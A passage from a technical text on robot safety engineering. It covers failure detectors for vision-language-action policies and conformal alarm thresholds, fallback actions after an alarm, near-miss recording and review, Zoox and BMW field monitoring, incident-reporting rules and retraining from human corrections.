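Researchers have built detectors that monitor the learned policy, or the scene in front of the robot, and estimate whether the current run will fail. They are meant to catch problems that a monitor measuring only distances to people would miss, such as a glass slipping from the gripper or a robot that has spent a minute grasping at empty air. In this work, "failure" nearly always means that the robot does not complete its task. A completed task can still include a close call, as in the warehouse example, so these detectors cannot replace distance measures.

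Most recent detectors are for vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed 80 to 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones. The experiments below use several of them, including OpenVLA, π0 and its variant π0-FAST.

### Signals that a run is going wrong

Sentinel, a detector from Agia's dissertation, combines two checks. One measures whether the policy's successive plans agree. Suppose a policy plans 50 moves, and the robot carries out the first five before the policy plans again. The 45 unused moves cover the same period as the first 45 moves of the new plan, so in a steady run the two should be similar. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, use a simple version of this measure:

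$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \left\lVert a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{\,j} \right\rVert.$$

Here $a_t^{\,j}$ is move $j$ of plan $t$, $K$ is the number of moves the robot carries out from each plan, and $M$ is the number of overlapping moves compared. A high value suggests erratic behaviour. Sentinel's own version samples many possible plans at each step (256 in the original experiments) and compares the whole set with the previous one, to allow for policies that have several good ways to do the same thing.

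A robot that keeps grasping at the same empty spot may produce very consistent plans. Sentinel's other check therefore uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to assess from the camera whether the robot is making progress on the task.

Results from Ma and colleagues suggest why consistency alone is not enough. They trained a small detector using only the size and consistency of planned moves, and measured its ROC-AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 71% at picking out the moments when π0-FAST was failing, but only 34% for π0. A likely reason is that π0-FAST often fails by swinging the arm about, while π0 tends to repeat unsuccessful grasps, which look calmer than normal work.

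FAIL-Detect, a 2025 system by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, learns only from successful runs and gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. In one of its best-performing methods, a neural network is trained on data from successful runs to copy the output of a fixed, random network. The copy is poor on unfamiliar data, so the size of the error serves as the score.

FAIL-Detect looks for unfamiliar situations and doesn't need examples of failure, which is convenient because failures on a real robot are slow and sometimes expensive to collect. But unfamiliar situations are often harmless, and a general-purpose robot meets them all the time. *SAFE* adapted FAIL-Detect's two best methods to policies that perform many tasks. Their average ROC-AUC was 75% and 80% on tasks from the training data, and 66% and 71% on new ones. The adapted versions also learned from failures, so these results don't directly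 test the original system.

*SAFE* itself uses a probe, a small neural network that reads the internal state of a larger one. The probe takes the numbers in the policy's final layer, just before the policy turns them into movements. In its simplest form, the failure score is

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),$$

where $e_\tau$ is the policy's internal state at step $\tau$, $g$ is the probe, and $\sigma$ converts the probe's output to a number between 0 and 1. The probe adds less than a millisecond to each step. To train it, engineers need access to the policy's internal states and a collection of both successful and failed runs, but they only have to label each run as a whole.

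The idea depends on different failures producing similar internal states in the policy. In simulation with π0-FAST, internal states from failed runs of different tasks fell in the same region. On a real arm with more varied tasks, the states from successes and failures were not clearly separated, and the probe was much less accurate.

The current scene can look normal just before a bad movement. In *REAP* (October 2026), Liu, Qing and colleagues therefore try to predict the result of a proposed movement. Their system, ReAP, has two parts, either of which can raise an alarm. One scores the current camera images. The other takes the policy's proposed moves, predicts a compressed description of the scene a few steps later (ten for most policies), and scores that description.

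To check that the predictions depended on the proposed moves, Liu and colleagues swapped in moves from a different run of the same task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, fell from 76% to 67%. The prediction adds about 14 milliseconds to the 67 the policy needs. Checking consistency by repeated sampling, as Sentinel does, brought the total to 224 milliseconds on the same computer.

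### Setting the threshold with functional conformal prediction

The operator has to decide how high a detector's score must be to raise an alarm. A fixed threshold works poorly because scores change during a normal run. For example, the score from the probe described above can only rise, and grasping may produce higher scores than moving through open space.

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold from past scores so that a chosen error rate holds if new cases resemble the old. Its functional form treats the whole curve of scores from one run as a single observation. In a simple version, the operator:

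1. uses one group of successful runs to calculate the mean score $\mu_t$ at each moment $t$;
2. takes $n$ other successful runs and finds the most that each one's score ever rose above the mean, $R_i = \max_t (s_{i,t} - \mu_t)$;
3. sorts these $n$ values and picks number $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false-alarm rate;
4. calls that value $q$ and sets the threshold to $\delta_t = \mu_t + q$.

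With 50 calibration runs and a 10% false-alarm rate, $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, which rounds up to 46. The operator therefore uses the 46th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.20, and a robot arm is picking up a box:

| Stage | Mean score in successful runs | Threshold | Score in the new run | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | No |
| Grasping | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 | No |
| Lifting | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.40 | Yes |

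The score is lower during lifting than during grasping, but it raises an alarm because successful runs usually score low at that stage.

The bound on false alarms comes from a counting argument. If a new successful run resembles the 50 calibration runs, its largest rise above the mean is equally likely to have any rank among the 51 values. It causes a false alarm only if it exceeds the 46th smallest calibration value, which means ranking in the top five. The chance of that is 5/51, or 9.8%.

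Taking the largest rise in each run makes the bound cover the whole run. If the operator set a separate threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate at each of 20 moments, and the scores at those moments were independent, 88% of successful runs would cause at least one false alarm. Real scores are not independent, but separate thresholds still add false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on OpenVLA, the image detector warned earlier with separate thresholds, but its balanced accuracy was 62%, against 74% with the functional method.

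The bound is calculated without failed runs, so it does not limit missed failures. A detector that gave every run a random score would still keep false alarms below 10%, but it would catch only about 10% of failures. To find out how many failures a detector misses, the operator has to test it on runs that failed.

The false-alarm rate also doesn't measure how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector catches 40 of them but also raises alarms on 10% of the successful runs. That gives 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of the alarms are correct. *SAFE* treats a score above the threshold as grounds to declare failure with a "nominal confidence" of $1-\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a reader could easily mistake this for a 90% chance of failure.

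Having few calibration runs also weakens the guarantee. With 50 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate an operator can guarantee is about 2%, because a 1% rate would require the 51st smallest of 50 values, which doesn't exist. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. Across sets of 50, the true rate varies around 9.8% with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so the rate for any one set could easily be 5% or 14%.

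Practical systems often depart from the simple version. Both *SAFE* and Liu and colleagues widen the gap between the mean and the threshold at moments when successful runs vary more. The counting argument still holds if the operator calculates these widths from separate runs. However, Liu and colleagues omit the $n+1$ correction from their quantile, so their method has no exact guarantee for a small sample.

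Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, and either can raise the alarm, the combined rate can reach $2\alpha$. In one ReAP test with OpenVLA, each detector had a target false-alarm rate of 15%. Together they caught 62 of 75 failures but raised false alarms on 21 of 75 successes, or 28%. With π0 and the same target, they caught 51 of 60 failures and raised false alarms on only 3 of 90 successes, or about 3%.

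The largest assumption in calibrating a threshold is that new runs will resemble the calibration runs. *SAFE* calibrated its thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, and the false-alarm rate exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. Retraining the policy can also make old thresholds outdated. Some methods adjust thresholds while the robot works.

### Accuracy and warning time

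Two more recent papers try to fix specific weaknesses of the *SAFE* probe. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, August 2026) addresses distribution shift. Ma and colleagues, in September, try to identify the moment when a run starts to go wrong. The four detectors were tested in quite different ways, so the figures below cannot be used to rank them.

| Source | Physical robot | Accuracy | Warning time |
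|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Franka arm, 13 tasks | ROC-AUC on new tasks: 78% on average in simulation, at most 64% on the real arm | Early in many simulated runs; after a freeze or slip in two examples on the real arm |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Franka arm, altered conditions | F1 score of 0.54 with π0 and 0.81 with π0-FAST | F1 does not measure timing |
| Ma and colleagues | None | ROC-AUC for whole runs of new tasks: 82% with π0, 50% with OpenVLA | Before the average start of failure, at the most accurate setting |
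| Liu and colleagues | Two-armed robot, three tasks | Balanced accuracy of 80%, both in simulation and on the real robot | In simulation, 5 to 8% of a run before failure started |

The *SAFE* experiment on the real arm used 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, with three tasks held back for testing. An ROC-AUC of 64% is better than guessing, but a successful run still gets a higher failure score than a failed run more than a third of the time. In simulation, runs stopped as soon as the robot succeeded, while failures continued to a time limit, so a detector that only counted seconds would have looked perfect. The researchers therefore cut the runs of each task to the same length before comparing their scores.

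The probe in *SAFE* learns from whole runs, so in training the first second of a failed run counts as a failure even if the robot was working normally. Ma and colleagues had people mark when each simulated run first went wrong. To limit the human labelling needed for training, they started with automatic labels based on the planned moves, then used human labels for only 15% of the runs from the training tasks, the ones the detector was least certain about. Their best version had an ROC-AUC of 91% at picking out failing moments in new tasks with π0, against 77% for the *SAFE* probe.

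The method worked less well with OpenVLA, where its two versions scored 50% and 56% on whole runs of new tasks. OpenVLA plans only one move at a time, so the method has no overlapping plans to compare. The number of training tasks may also matter. Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and tested on seven, the reverse of the split in *SAFE*. With π0-FAST, the *SAFE* probe scored 70% on new tasks in their experiments, compared with 80% in *SAFE*.

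To prepare a detector for distribution shift, Rajaprakash and colleagues ran the policy in slightly altered versions of familiar situations, for example with a distracting object added or the instruction reworded. They used these runs to train the probe and set its threshold. On the real arm, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54 with π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with π0-FAST.

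More than half of the test runs failed, so predicting failure every time would achieve an F1 score of 0.73 with π0 and 0.77 with π0-FAST. The improved detector beat this rule with π0-FAST, but did not beat it with π0 at any threshold tested. This rule would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish a task, so a higher F1 score does not by itself make a detector good enough to use.

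Data from real robots were also scarce. The π0 calibration set contained only 23 successful runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 4%. Simulation may help, since a probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on real runs, scored 0.52, against 0.48 for one that used only real data. But adding many more kinds of alteration in simulation generally made detection worse. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change in unforeseen ways.

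Liu and colleagues give the clearest figures on warning time. In simulation with OpenVLA, ReAP caught about 61 of 75 failures and raised the alarm an average of 8% of the run's length before the failure began. A failed run lasted 535 steps at 20 steps a second, so the warning came about 43 steps, or roughly two seconds, ahead. With π0, it caught about 47 of 60 failures, and the average warning was just over one second.

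Two seconds would be long enough for the warehouse robot in the earlier example to stop, but not for a remote helper to step in. The average may also make the detector look better than it is. It leaves out the failures that ReAP missed, and an alarm that came very early for an unrelated reason would raise it. A vision-language model, rather than a person, estimated when each failure began.

On the physical robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test runs of each. It had learned from earlier runs of the same tasks. In a simulated test, its balanced accuracy was 77% on familiar tasks and 68% on new ones. The experiments recorded the alarms without acting on them, so they do not show whether responding to an alarm would have improved the outcome.

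### What the robot should do after an alarm

A detector is useful only if the robot can do something better than carry on. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, an October paper, tested this in simulation with π0.5, a successor to π0. Their monitor raised an alarm when the arm stalled late in a run. One of two interventions then took control for 40 steps before handing back to the policy:

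- a learned corrector, a small neural network trained on successful rescues, which read the robot's joint angles and chose new movements;
- a simple retreat, which moved the arm back to its position 120 steps earlier.

The policy's movements are partly random, so a failed run may succeed on a second attempt without any help. As a control, the researchers also reran the policy from the same starting scene with no intervention. They tested the corrector on 972 pairs of runs for each of four tasks. They tested the retreat on 972 pairs for the hammer task and 324 for each of the others.

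| Task | Success without help | Change with corrector | Change with retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | 54% | +13.5 points | +14.9 points |
| Rotate a QR code | 61% | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Place an object to the left | 38% | +2.3 | −5.6 |
| Place an object to the right | 34% | −0.8 | +1.5 |

Both interventions helped with the hammer task, and neither had a detectable effect on the other three. The corrector and the retreat did not differ detectably, but some of the intervals were too wide to show that they were equivalent.

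The placebo changes how the hammer result looks. With the corrector, 63.5% of the runs that had failed without help succeeded. But 43.2% also succeeded on a plain rerun, so about two-thirds of the apparent rescues would probably have happened anyway. An intervention can also spoil runs that would have succeeded. If $b$ is the success rate without help, $\rho$ is the share of failures rescued and $\beta$ is the share of successes spoiled, the net change is

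$$\Delta = \rho(1-b) - \beta b.$$

For the hammer task this gives $0.635 \times 0.46 - 0.291 \times 0.54$, or 13.5 percentage points. A plain rerun rescues 43.2% of failures and spoils 36.8% of successes, and the two effects cancel out. A developer who counted only the rescued runs would conclude that even a plain rerun has a large benefit.

More sophisticated methods did not do better. A timer that triggered the retreat at a fixed moment, regardless of the arm's movement, raised success on the hammer task by 15.3 points, while a motion planner with full knowledge of the simulated scene lowered it by about 15. Pausing the arm changed success by less than two points, but a fallback that does not help the robot finish can still be worth having for safety.

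Sheng and colleagues measured only task success, and they warn that a badly timed retreat could cause a collision on a real robot. In the task of placing an object to the left, the share of would-be successes that failed was about 13 percentage points higher with the retreat than with a plain rerun. On a real robot, a person may also have reached into the space the arm is returning to. The safety layer therefore has to check a retreat like any other movement.

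The best response probably depends on the failure. If a robot is grasping at empty air, stopping to ask for help does little harm. If a glass is slipping, stopping may not prevent the fall, and lowering the glass onto a nearby surface could be better. Most of the detectors here produce only one number, which isn't enough to choose between these responses. False alarms also matter, because a harmless pause is easier to tolerate ten times a day than a sudden retreat.

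### Why stopping can be dangerous for a legged robot

A wheeled robot usually stays upright when its motors stop. A humanoid may fall over, because it has to keep adjusting its legs to balance, and if it is walking it may need another step before it can stand still. In a simple model that treats the robot as a weight on a light leg, the foot has to land a distance

$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}}$$

ahead of the centre of mass for the robot to come to rest. Here $v$ is its speed, $h$ is the height of its centre of mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At one metre per second, with a centre of mass 0.9 metres high, the distance is about 0.3 metres. Cutting the power would prevent that step.

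A humanoid robot can injure someone when it falls. If a uniform pole 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would fall differently, but anyone closer to it than roughly its own height could be in danger.

Another fallback is to sit down, as Agility's Digit 5 can. A robot that kneels or sits has a shorter distance to fall. Lowering a 60-kilogram robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres reduces the energy that a fall could release from about 530 to 235 joules. Once the robot rests stably on the floor, it can also switch off its motors with much less risk of toppling.

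The robot has to keep its balance while it kneels. If the failing policy controls only the arms, the robot can freeze them while a separate controller lowers its body. If the balancing policy is failing, the fallback needs another controller that can still keep the robot upright. The alarm also has to come early enough for the robot to finish kneeling, so half a second of warning before a fall is too little if kneeling takes two seconds.

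## Recording events and choosing which to examine

An alarm can stop a robot in time, but engineers can learn from the event only if the robot saved the data leading up to it. Robots produce too much data to keep it all. If a mobile robot's cameras and laser scanners produce 50 megabytes a second, the robot produces 1.4 terabytes in an eight-hour shift, and a fleet of 200 produces nearly 300 terabytes. The operator therefore has to choose which moments to keep, and then which of those a person should examine.

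### From trigger to record

The usual solution is a rolling buffer, a block of memory that holds the latest readings and overwrites the oldest. A trigger is a condition that makes the robot copy the buffer into permanent storage and keep recording for a few more seconds. At 50 megabytes a second, a 30-second buffer needs only 1.5 gigabytes. In the warehouse example, the worker stepped out 0.2 seconds before the alarm, so a recording that began with the alarm would have missed the moment when the policy should have braked.

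Cars already carry event recorders, mainly for crashes. European rules published on EUR-Lex define an event as a crash or other physical occurrence that reaches a trigger threshold or sets off a restraint such as an airbag. The threshold is normally a sudden change in speed, which many near misses don't involve. A robot needs other triggers, such as a small gap between it and a person or object, a high score from a failure detector, a switch to the fallback or a call for remote help.

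| What to save | Why engineers need it |
|---|---|
| Sensor readings | To run new software on the same scene |
| The policy's proposed actions | To see what the robot would have done without the fallback |
| The monitor's scores, including low ones | To tell a late alarm from a missing one, and to try other thresholds |
| Versions of the policy, monitor and trigger | To link a fault to a release |
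| Hours, distance and encounters with people | To turn counts into rates |

The proposed actions are easy to overlook. Without them, a log of the warehouse robot's movements would appear to show good driving, because the fallback stopped the robot before it reached the worker.

The last row of the table is exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have happened. Robots have to log it all the time, including on days when nothing goes wrong, because a count of near misses is useless without it. Here are two invented sites:

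| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | 12 | 20 |
| Robot hours | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Encounters with people | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Near misses per 1,000 hours | 3 | 1 |
| Near misses per 1,000 encounters | 0.5 | 1 |

Site B has more near misses in total, but site A has three times as many per hour of work. Site A is much busier, and its robots handle each encounter better. The rate per hour is more useful for judging how much danger the workers face, and the rate per encounter is more useful for comparing the software.

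Exposure matters even when the count is zero. If a robot has no near misses in $T$ hours, and near misses occur independently at a steady rate, the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is about $3/T$. Having no near misses in 300 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of 10 per 1,000 hours, which is higher than the rate at either site.

### Why most saved events are false alarms

Suppose a fleet has a million encounters with people, of which 100 are real near misses. A trigger that catches 95% of them and misfires on 1% of the rest will save 95 real near misses and 9,999 other events. Fewer than one saved event in a hundred is real. In general, if a share $p$ of encounters are near misses, and the trigger catches a share $s$ of those and misfires on a share $f$ of the others, the share of saved events that are real is

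$$\frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}.$$

When $p$ is tiny, the share of saved events that are real depends far more on the false-trigger rate than on the catch rate. Catching all 100 near misses would barely change that share, while cutting the false-trigger rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about half. However, a stricter threshold would usually miss some real events too. A needless recording is also much less disruptive than a needless stop, so it makes sense for the recording trigger to be more sensitive than the fallback trigger.

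The operator can then remove false events in stages. In this example, an automatic filter keeps 90% of the real near misses and 5% of the false events. A reviewer then watches each remaining clip for two minutes, keeping 95% of the real near misses among them and 10% of the false events.

| Stage | Real near misses left | Other events left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
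| After the trigger | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| After the automatic filter | 86 | 500 | 15% |
| After a short look | 81 | 50 | 62% |

The filter cuts the time the reviewer needs for the short look from about 336 hours to about 20. Engineers then have 131 events left to study in detail, but the later stages have discarded 14 real near misses that the trigger had caught.

A filter can outperform the trigger because it runs after the event, with more computing power and a recording of what the person did next. It could replay the encounter with the timing slightly shifted, or use an automated critic like Waymo's. But if it relies on the robot's own perception software, it will miss the same people the robot missed.

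Engineers then group the remaining events by cause. If 40 of the 81 near misses come from late braking at shelf ends, they can study a few of them closely and use the size of the group to decide what to fix first. Events that look alike can have different causes, so engineers should examine more than one from each group.

### Estimating what the trigger missed

In the example, the trigger left nearly 990,000 encounters unrecorded, five of them real near misses. The operator doesn't know about those five, but can look for them by saving some encounters at random, whether or not they set off the trigger, and having people review them.

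Random checks for missed near misses must cover many encounters when near misses are rare. If reviewers check 2,000 random encounters and find none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. In a set of about a million encounters, that still allows for almost 1,500 missed near misses. To lower that limit to 100, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 encounters and still find none.

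Sampling heavily where misses seem likely is more efficient. If 20,000 encounters scored just below the trigger's threshold, checking 2,000 of them and finding nothing gives an upper limit of 30 near misses for the whole group. Each near miss found in this one-in-ten sample would represent about ten in the group. This method won't find people whom the sensors never detected, so the operator still needs some randomly chosen footage, preferably from ceiling cameras.

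Random recordings also show what normal operation looks like, which triggered records cannot. Suppose 30% of near misses happened on wet floors. If random samples show that floors are wet 10% of the time, the near-miss rate is nearly four times as high on wet floors as on dry ones. If floors are wet 30% of the time, the two rates are the same.

Updating the trigger can also change the number of records. Running the old and new triggers side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the change comes from the trigger and how much from the robots' behaviour.

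### Two recalls at Zoox

Two safety recalls by Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, show how a single event can lead to a search for others. In a software recall, a company formally declares a safety defect and describes the remedy, which may be an update that needs no visit to a garage. Zoox reported the first case to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025).

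On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox analysed the event and monitored its field data for similar ones at or near intersections. By 5 December it had identified 62 cases in which a vehicle crossed a lane line unnecessarily. None led to a collision, but some vehicles could stop in front of oncoming traffic, where another driver might not react in time.

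The crossings happened when Zoox's software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, responded to unexpected changes of route, or tried clumsily to avoid blocking cross traffic. An update on 7 November dealt with some of the events. Zoox kept monitoring, developed a second update in December and installed it on all affected vehicles in use on public roads by 19 December, 115 days after the wide turn. The recall covered software on 332 vehicles.

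If Zoox had studied only the first turn, it might have fixed one cause and left the others. But the cars stayed on the road while it collected more cases. The filing gives no mileage and doesn't say how many of the 62 crossings happened before the November update and how many after, so an outsider can't calculate how often the fault occurred or how much the first update helped.

The second case involved a single event. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox robotaxi encountered heavy smoke on 20 June 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had marked off with cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote helper, and first responders put out cones that blocked two of the three through-lanes.

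Zoox reviewed its data and found no other event of this kind, but its safety committee still decided on 7 July to issue a recall. The company added interim measures to keep its vehicles away from active fires, then released an update on 15 July, 25 days after the event. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox identified no injuries.

One event gives little information about frequency. If such encounters happen independently, a single observation is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.03 to 5.6 encounters over the same amount of driving. The reason for acting was what could happen if a car drove into an emergency scene again.

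Searching the logs for smoke was probably also harder than searching for lane crossings. Software can look for lane crossings by comparing a car's recorded position with a map. If the car failed to recognise smoke, the log may have no label for it, so a search for similar events could miss some.

### BMW's review of every emergency stop

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour while the driver looks away from the road. The paper gives the example of a dedicated team that works around the clock and analyses every minimal risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet. In these manoeuvres, which are rare enough for people to examine each one, the car stops itself because it can't safely continue and the driver has not taken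 over.

If these stops cluster unexpectedly in one region or on one stretch of road, preset criteria require BMW to shut the system down there immediately. Werling and colleagues want this monitoring to catch hazards that developers overlooked and conditions that differ from what they assumed. They also point out that the mix of hazards may change over time, possibly because of automated cars themselves.

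The criteria have to allow for chance. Suppose each of 1,000 road sections averages two such stops a month. Even if nothing is wrong, each section has about a 0.45% chance of seven or more in a month, so four or five sections would reach that number in an average month. Requiring ten stops would cut this to about one section every two years, but BMW would react more slowly to a real problem.

The car itself initiates every minimal risk manoeuvre, so the trigger rarely activates by mistake. But it catches only problems that the car detects. A system that misjudges a turn and keeps driving, as Zoox's robotaxi did at first, would not activate it. Werling and colleagues report that the system is operating within expected norms, but give no field counts or rates.

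### Machine triggers and human reports

People can report events that no trigger was designed to catch, and can sometimes explain why they happened. The best-known reporting scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others send in confidential accounts of close calls. NASA staff may call the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the reporter's name. They alert airlines or manufacturers to serious problems and publish the anonymous reports in a database.

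The scheme is a response to people's fear of reporting incidents. In 1966 Bobbie Allen, a US aviation safety official, said that people withheld incident information because they feared lawsuits, regulation and punishment. NASA has no power to punish anyone and does not pass the reports to the FAA. Someone who unintentionally broke a rule, without causing an accident, can also avoid a penalty by proving that they filed a report, but only once every five years.

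Workers around robots may have similar reasons not to report near misses. A worker who stepped in front of a robot may expect to be blamed, and someone whose last report led to no visible change may not bother to file another. An operator could send the reports to a group outside the workers' line of management. Anonymity would be harder to promise, because the robot's video may show who was there.

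Voluntary reports are a poor basis for estimating rates because nobody knows what share of events people report, but they can establish a minimum count. From 1988 to 1994, the aviation scheme received 34,404 reports of aircraft overshooting their assigned altitude. NASA treats this number as a lower bound, which can be enough to show that a problem needs attention.

Combining human reports with machine records can give a rough estimate of what both missed. If triggers record $n_1$ real near misses, workers report $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both sets, the estimated total is

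$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

With 60 events recorded by triggers, 20 reported by workers and 12 in both sets, the estimated total is 60 × 20 / 12 = 100. The two sets together contain 68 events, so about 32 are in neither. This estimate works only if the sources are independent. Both probably record the most dramatic events, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

### Which events companies have to log or report

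US rules for automated vehicles focus on crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the companies it names to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. They must report within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an airbag deploys, or an automated vehicle needs a tow. They report most other automated-vehicle crashes that damage property monthly.

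If a robotaxi makes another car swerve into a wall, its operator has to report the crash, even if the robotaxi touched nothing. The order requires no report if the other car just misses the wall.

In May 2026 NHTSA rejected a requirement to report near misses and successful automated interventions, saying it would add to companies' workload (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). The agency also declined to collect total fleet mileage, explaining that its reporting order is meant to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies. It can request mileage in a later investigation, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

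The objection about workload has some merit. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reportable crashes of automated vehicles a year and allows two hours for each report. If near misses outnumbered crashes by 11 to one, as in the 100-Car study, individual reports on them would take about 119,000 hours a year, compared with 19,208 for the whole current scheme. Reporting a yearly near-miss rate for each company would take far less work, but the public would need the mileage as well as the counts to use it.

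The regulator also learns of some events that did not end in a crash. Zoox told NHTSA about the smoke encounter within five days, as required under a federal programme that exempts some automated vehicles from certain standards. Under the general order, the agency can also consider non-crash incidents and open investigations into them. Manufacturers must report safety defects however they discover them.

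The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, class emergency manoeuvres to prevent a collision as "non-critical occurrences". Each year, manufacturers must report specified types of occurrence as totals per hour of operation or per kilometre. They have one month to report some of the more serious ones, such as a failure to reach a safe stop when necessary.

The list does not name collision-avoiding manoeuvres, but it introduces its examples of driving performance with "such as", so it could include them. Manufacturers need to check the current wording, because the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026.

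In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation 185 on automated driving and a parallel global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Under the draft of the global regulation, manufacturers must report both "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and vehicles must record safety data (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

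It is hard to predict which near misses will count as significant. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, commented that the draft's term was broad and lacked numerical limits, and complained that the injury threshold could cover someone who gets a bandage from a pharmacy. The alliance wants the limits to match those in the existing US order, which would exclude most near misses. Adoption does not automatically change US law, because each participating country decides through its own process what to incorporate (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

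These vehicle rules don't cover warehouse robots or humanoids in factories. The EU Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require certain machines to log interventions and the versions of safety software installed after sale, and to keep that log for five years after each upload. Some autonomous machines will also have to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. Authorities can request these records to check compliance, but the regulation doesn't set up routine reporting of near misses. In the United States, employers generally have to record work-related injuries that need more than first aid, but not near misses.

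### The privacy cost of recording bystanders

A robot's cameras record people who never agreed to it, and most of the recordings show nothing dangerous. In the earlier example, the trigger saved about 105 harmless encounters for every real near miss. If each clip showed three people, the operator's files would contain about 30,000 appearances by people from false triggers alone. Random sampling adds more footage of people, and reviewers have to watch some of it.

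Reducing false triggers saves time and protects privacy, because the robot records fewer harmless events. An operator can also delete harmless clips soon after review, limit who may watch the rest, and keep a list of positions and speeds instead of video. That list is enough to recalculate a gap or a time to collision. Engineers need video, however, to test whether a new camera model would have noticed a person the old one missed, so they have a reason to keep the video of the most serious events.

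Blurring faces only partly protects workers' privacy. Colleagues may still recognise a worker from their clothes, their walk or the time of their shift, and blurred images may be less useful for training a model that has to judge where someone is looking. Workers may object less to being recorded than to a manager using the recording to check how fast they work. Those who expect this have another reason not to report close calls.

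## Retraining on rare cases

A near-miss record shows what went wrong, but training needs a signal for what the robot should do instead. The warehouse robot's log records the policy failing to brake for a worker, and a new policy trained to copy that log would learn the same fault. The log also records the fallback's emergency stop, but copying that would teach the robot to stop late instead of slowing down before the end of the shelf, as a careful driver would. Engineers can get a better signal from a person's correction, a label of success or failure, or a simulator. Sometimes they can also delete the demonstrations that taught the fault.

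### Corrections from people

A policy trained only on good demonstrations has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps on average. In a 500-step run, it would spend an average of about 107 steps off course if it never recovered, and about five if it recovered within 10 steps.

In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot runs its own policy, and an expert labels the right action for each situation it reaches. Engineers add these labels to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process. The data then cover the situations that the policy's mistakes lead to.

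Experts struggle to choose the right movement at every moment without holding the controls. In HG-DAgger, a 2019 version of DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over only when it needs help. Sirius later applied this idea to deployed robots. It gave extra weight to the corrections and little or no weight to the moments just before them, when the policy was probably already going wrong.

Corrections need some cleaning before engineers can train on them. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used HG-DAgger to prepare its starting policies and kept only stretches of about a second under continuous human control. It also dropped the start of each takeover, when operators may hesitate or move abruptly.

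Another filter excluded the examples in each training batch on which the policy's error was unusually large. This limits the damage from bad recordings, but rare cases are also likely to produce large errors, so the filter could discard the examples that engineers collected after a near miss. The paper acknowledges that a large error does not prove that the person's action was wrong.

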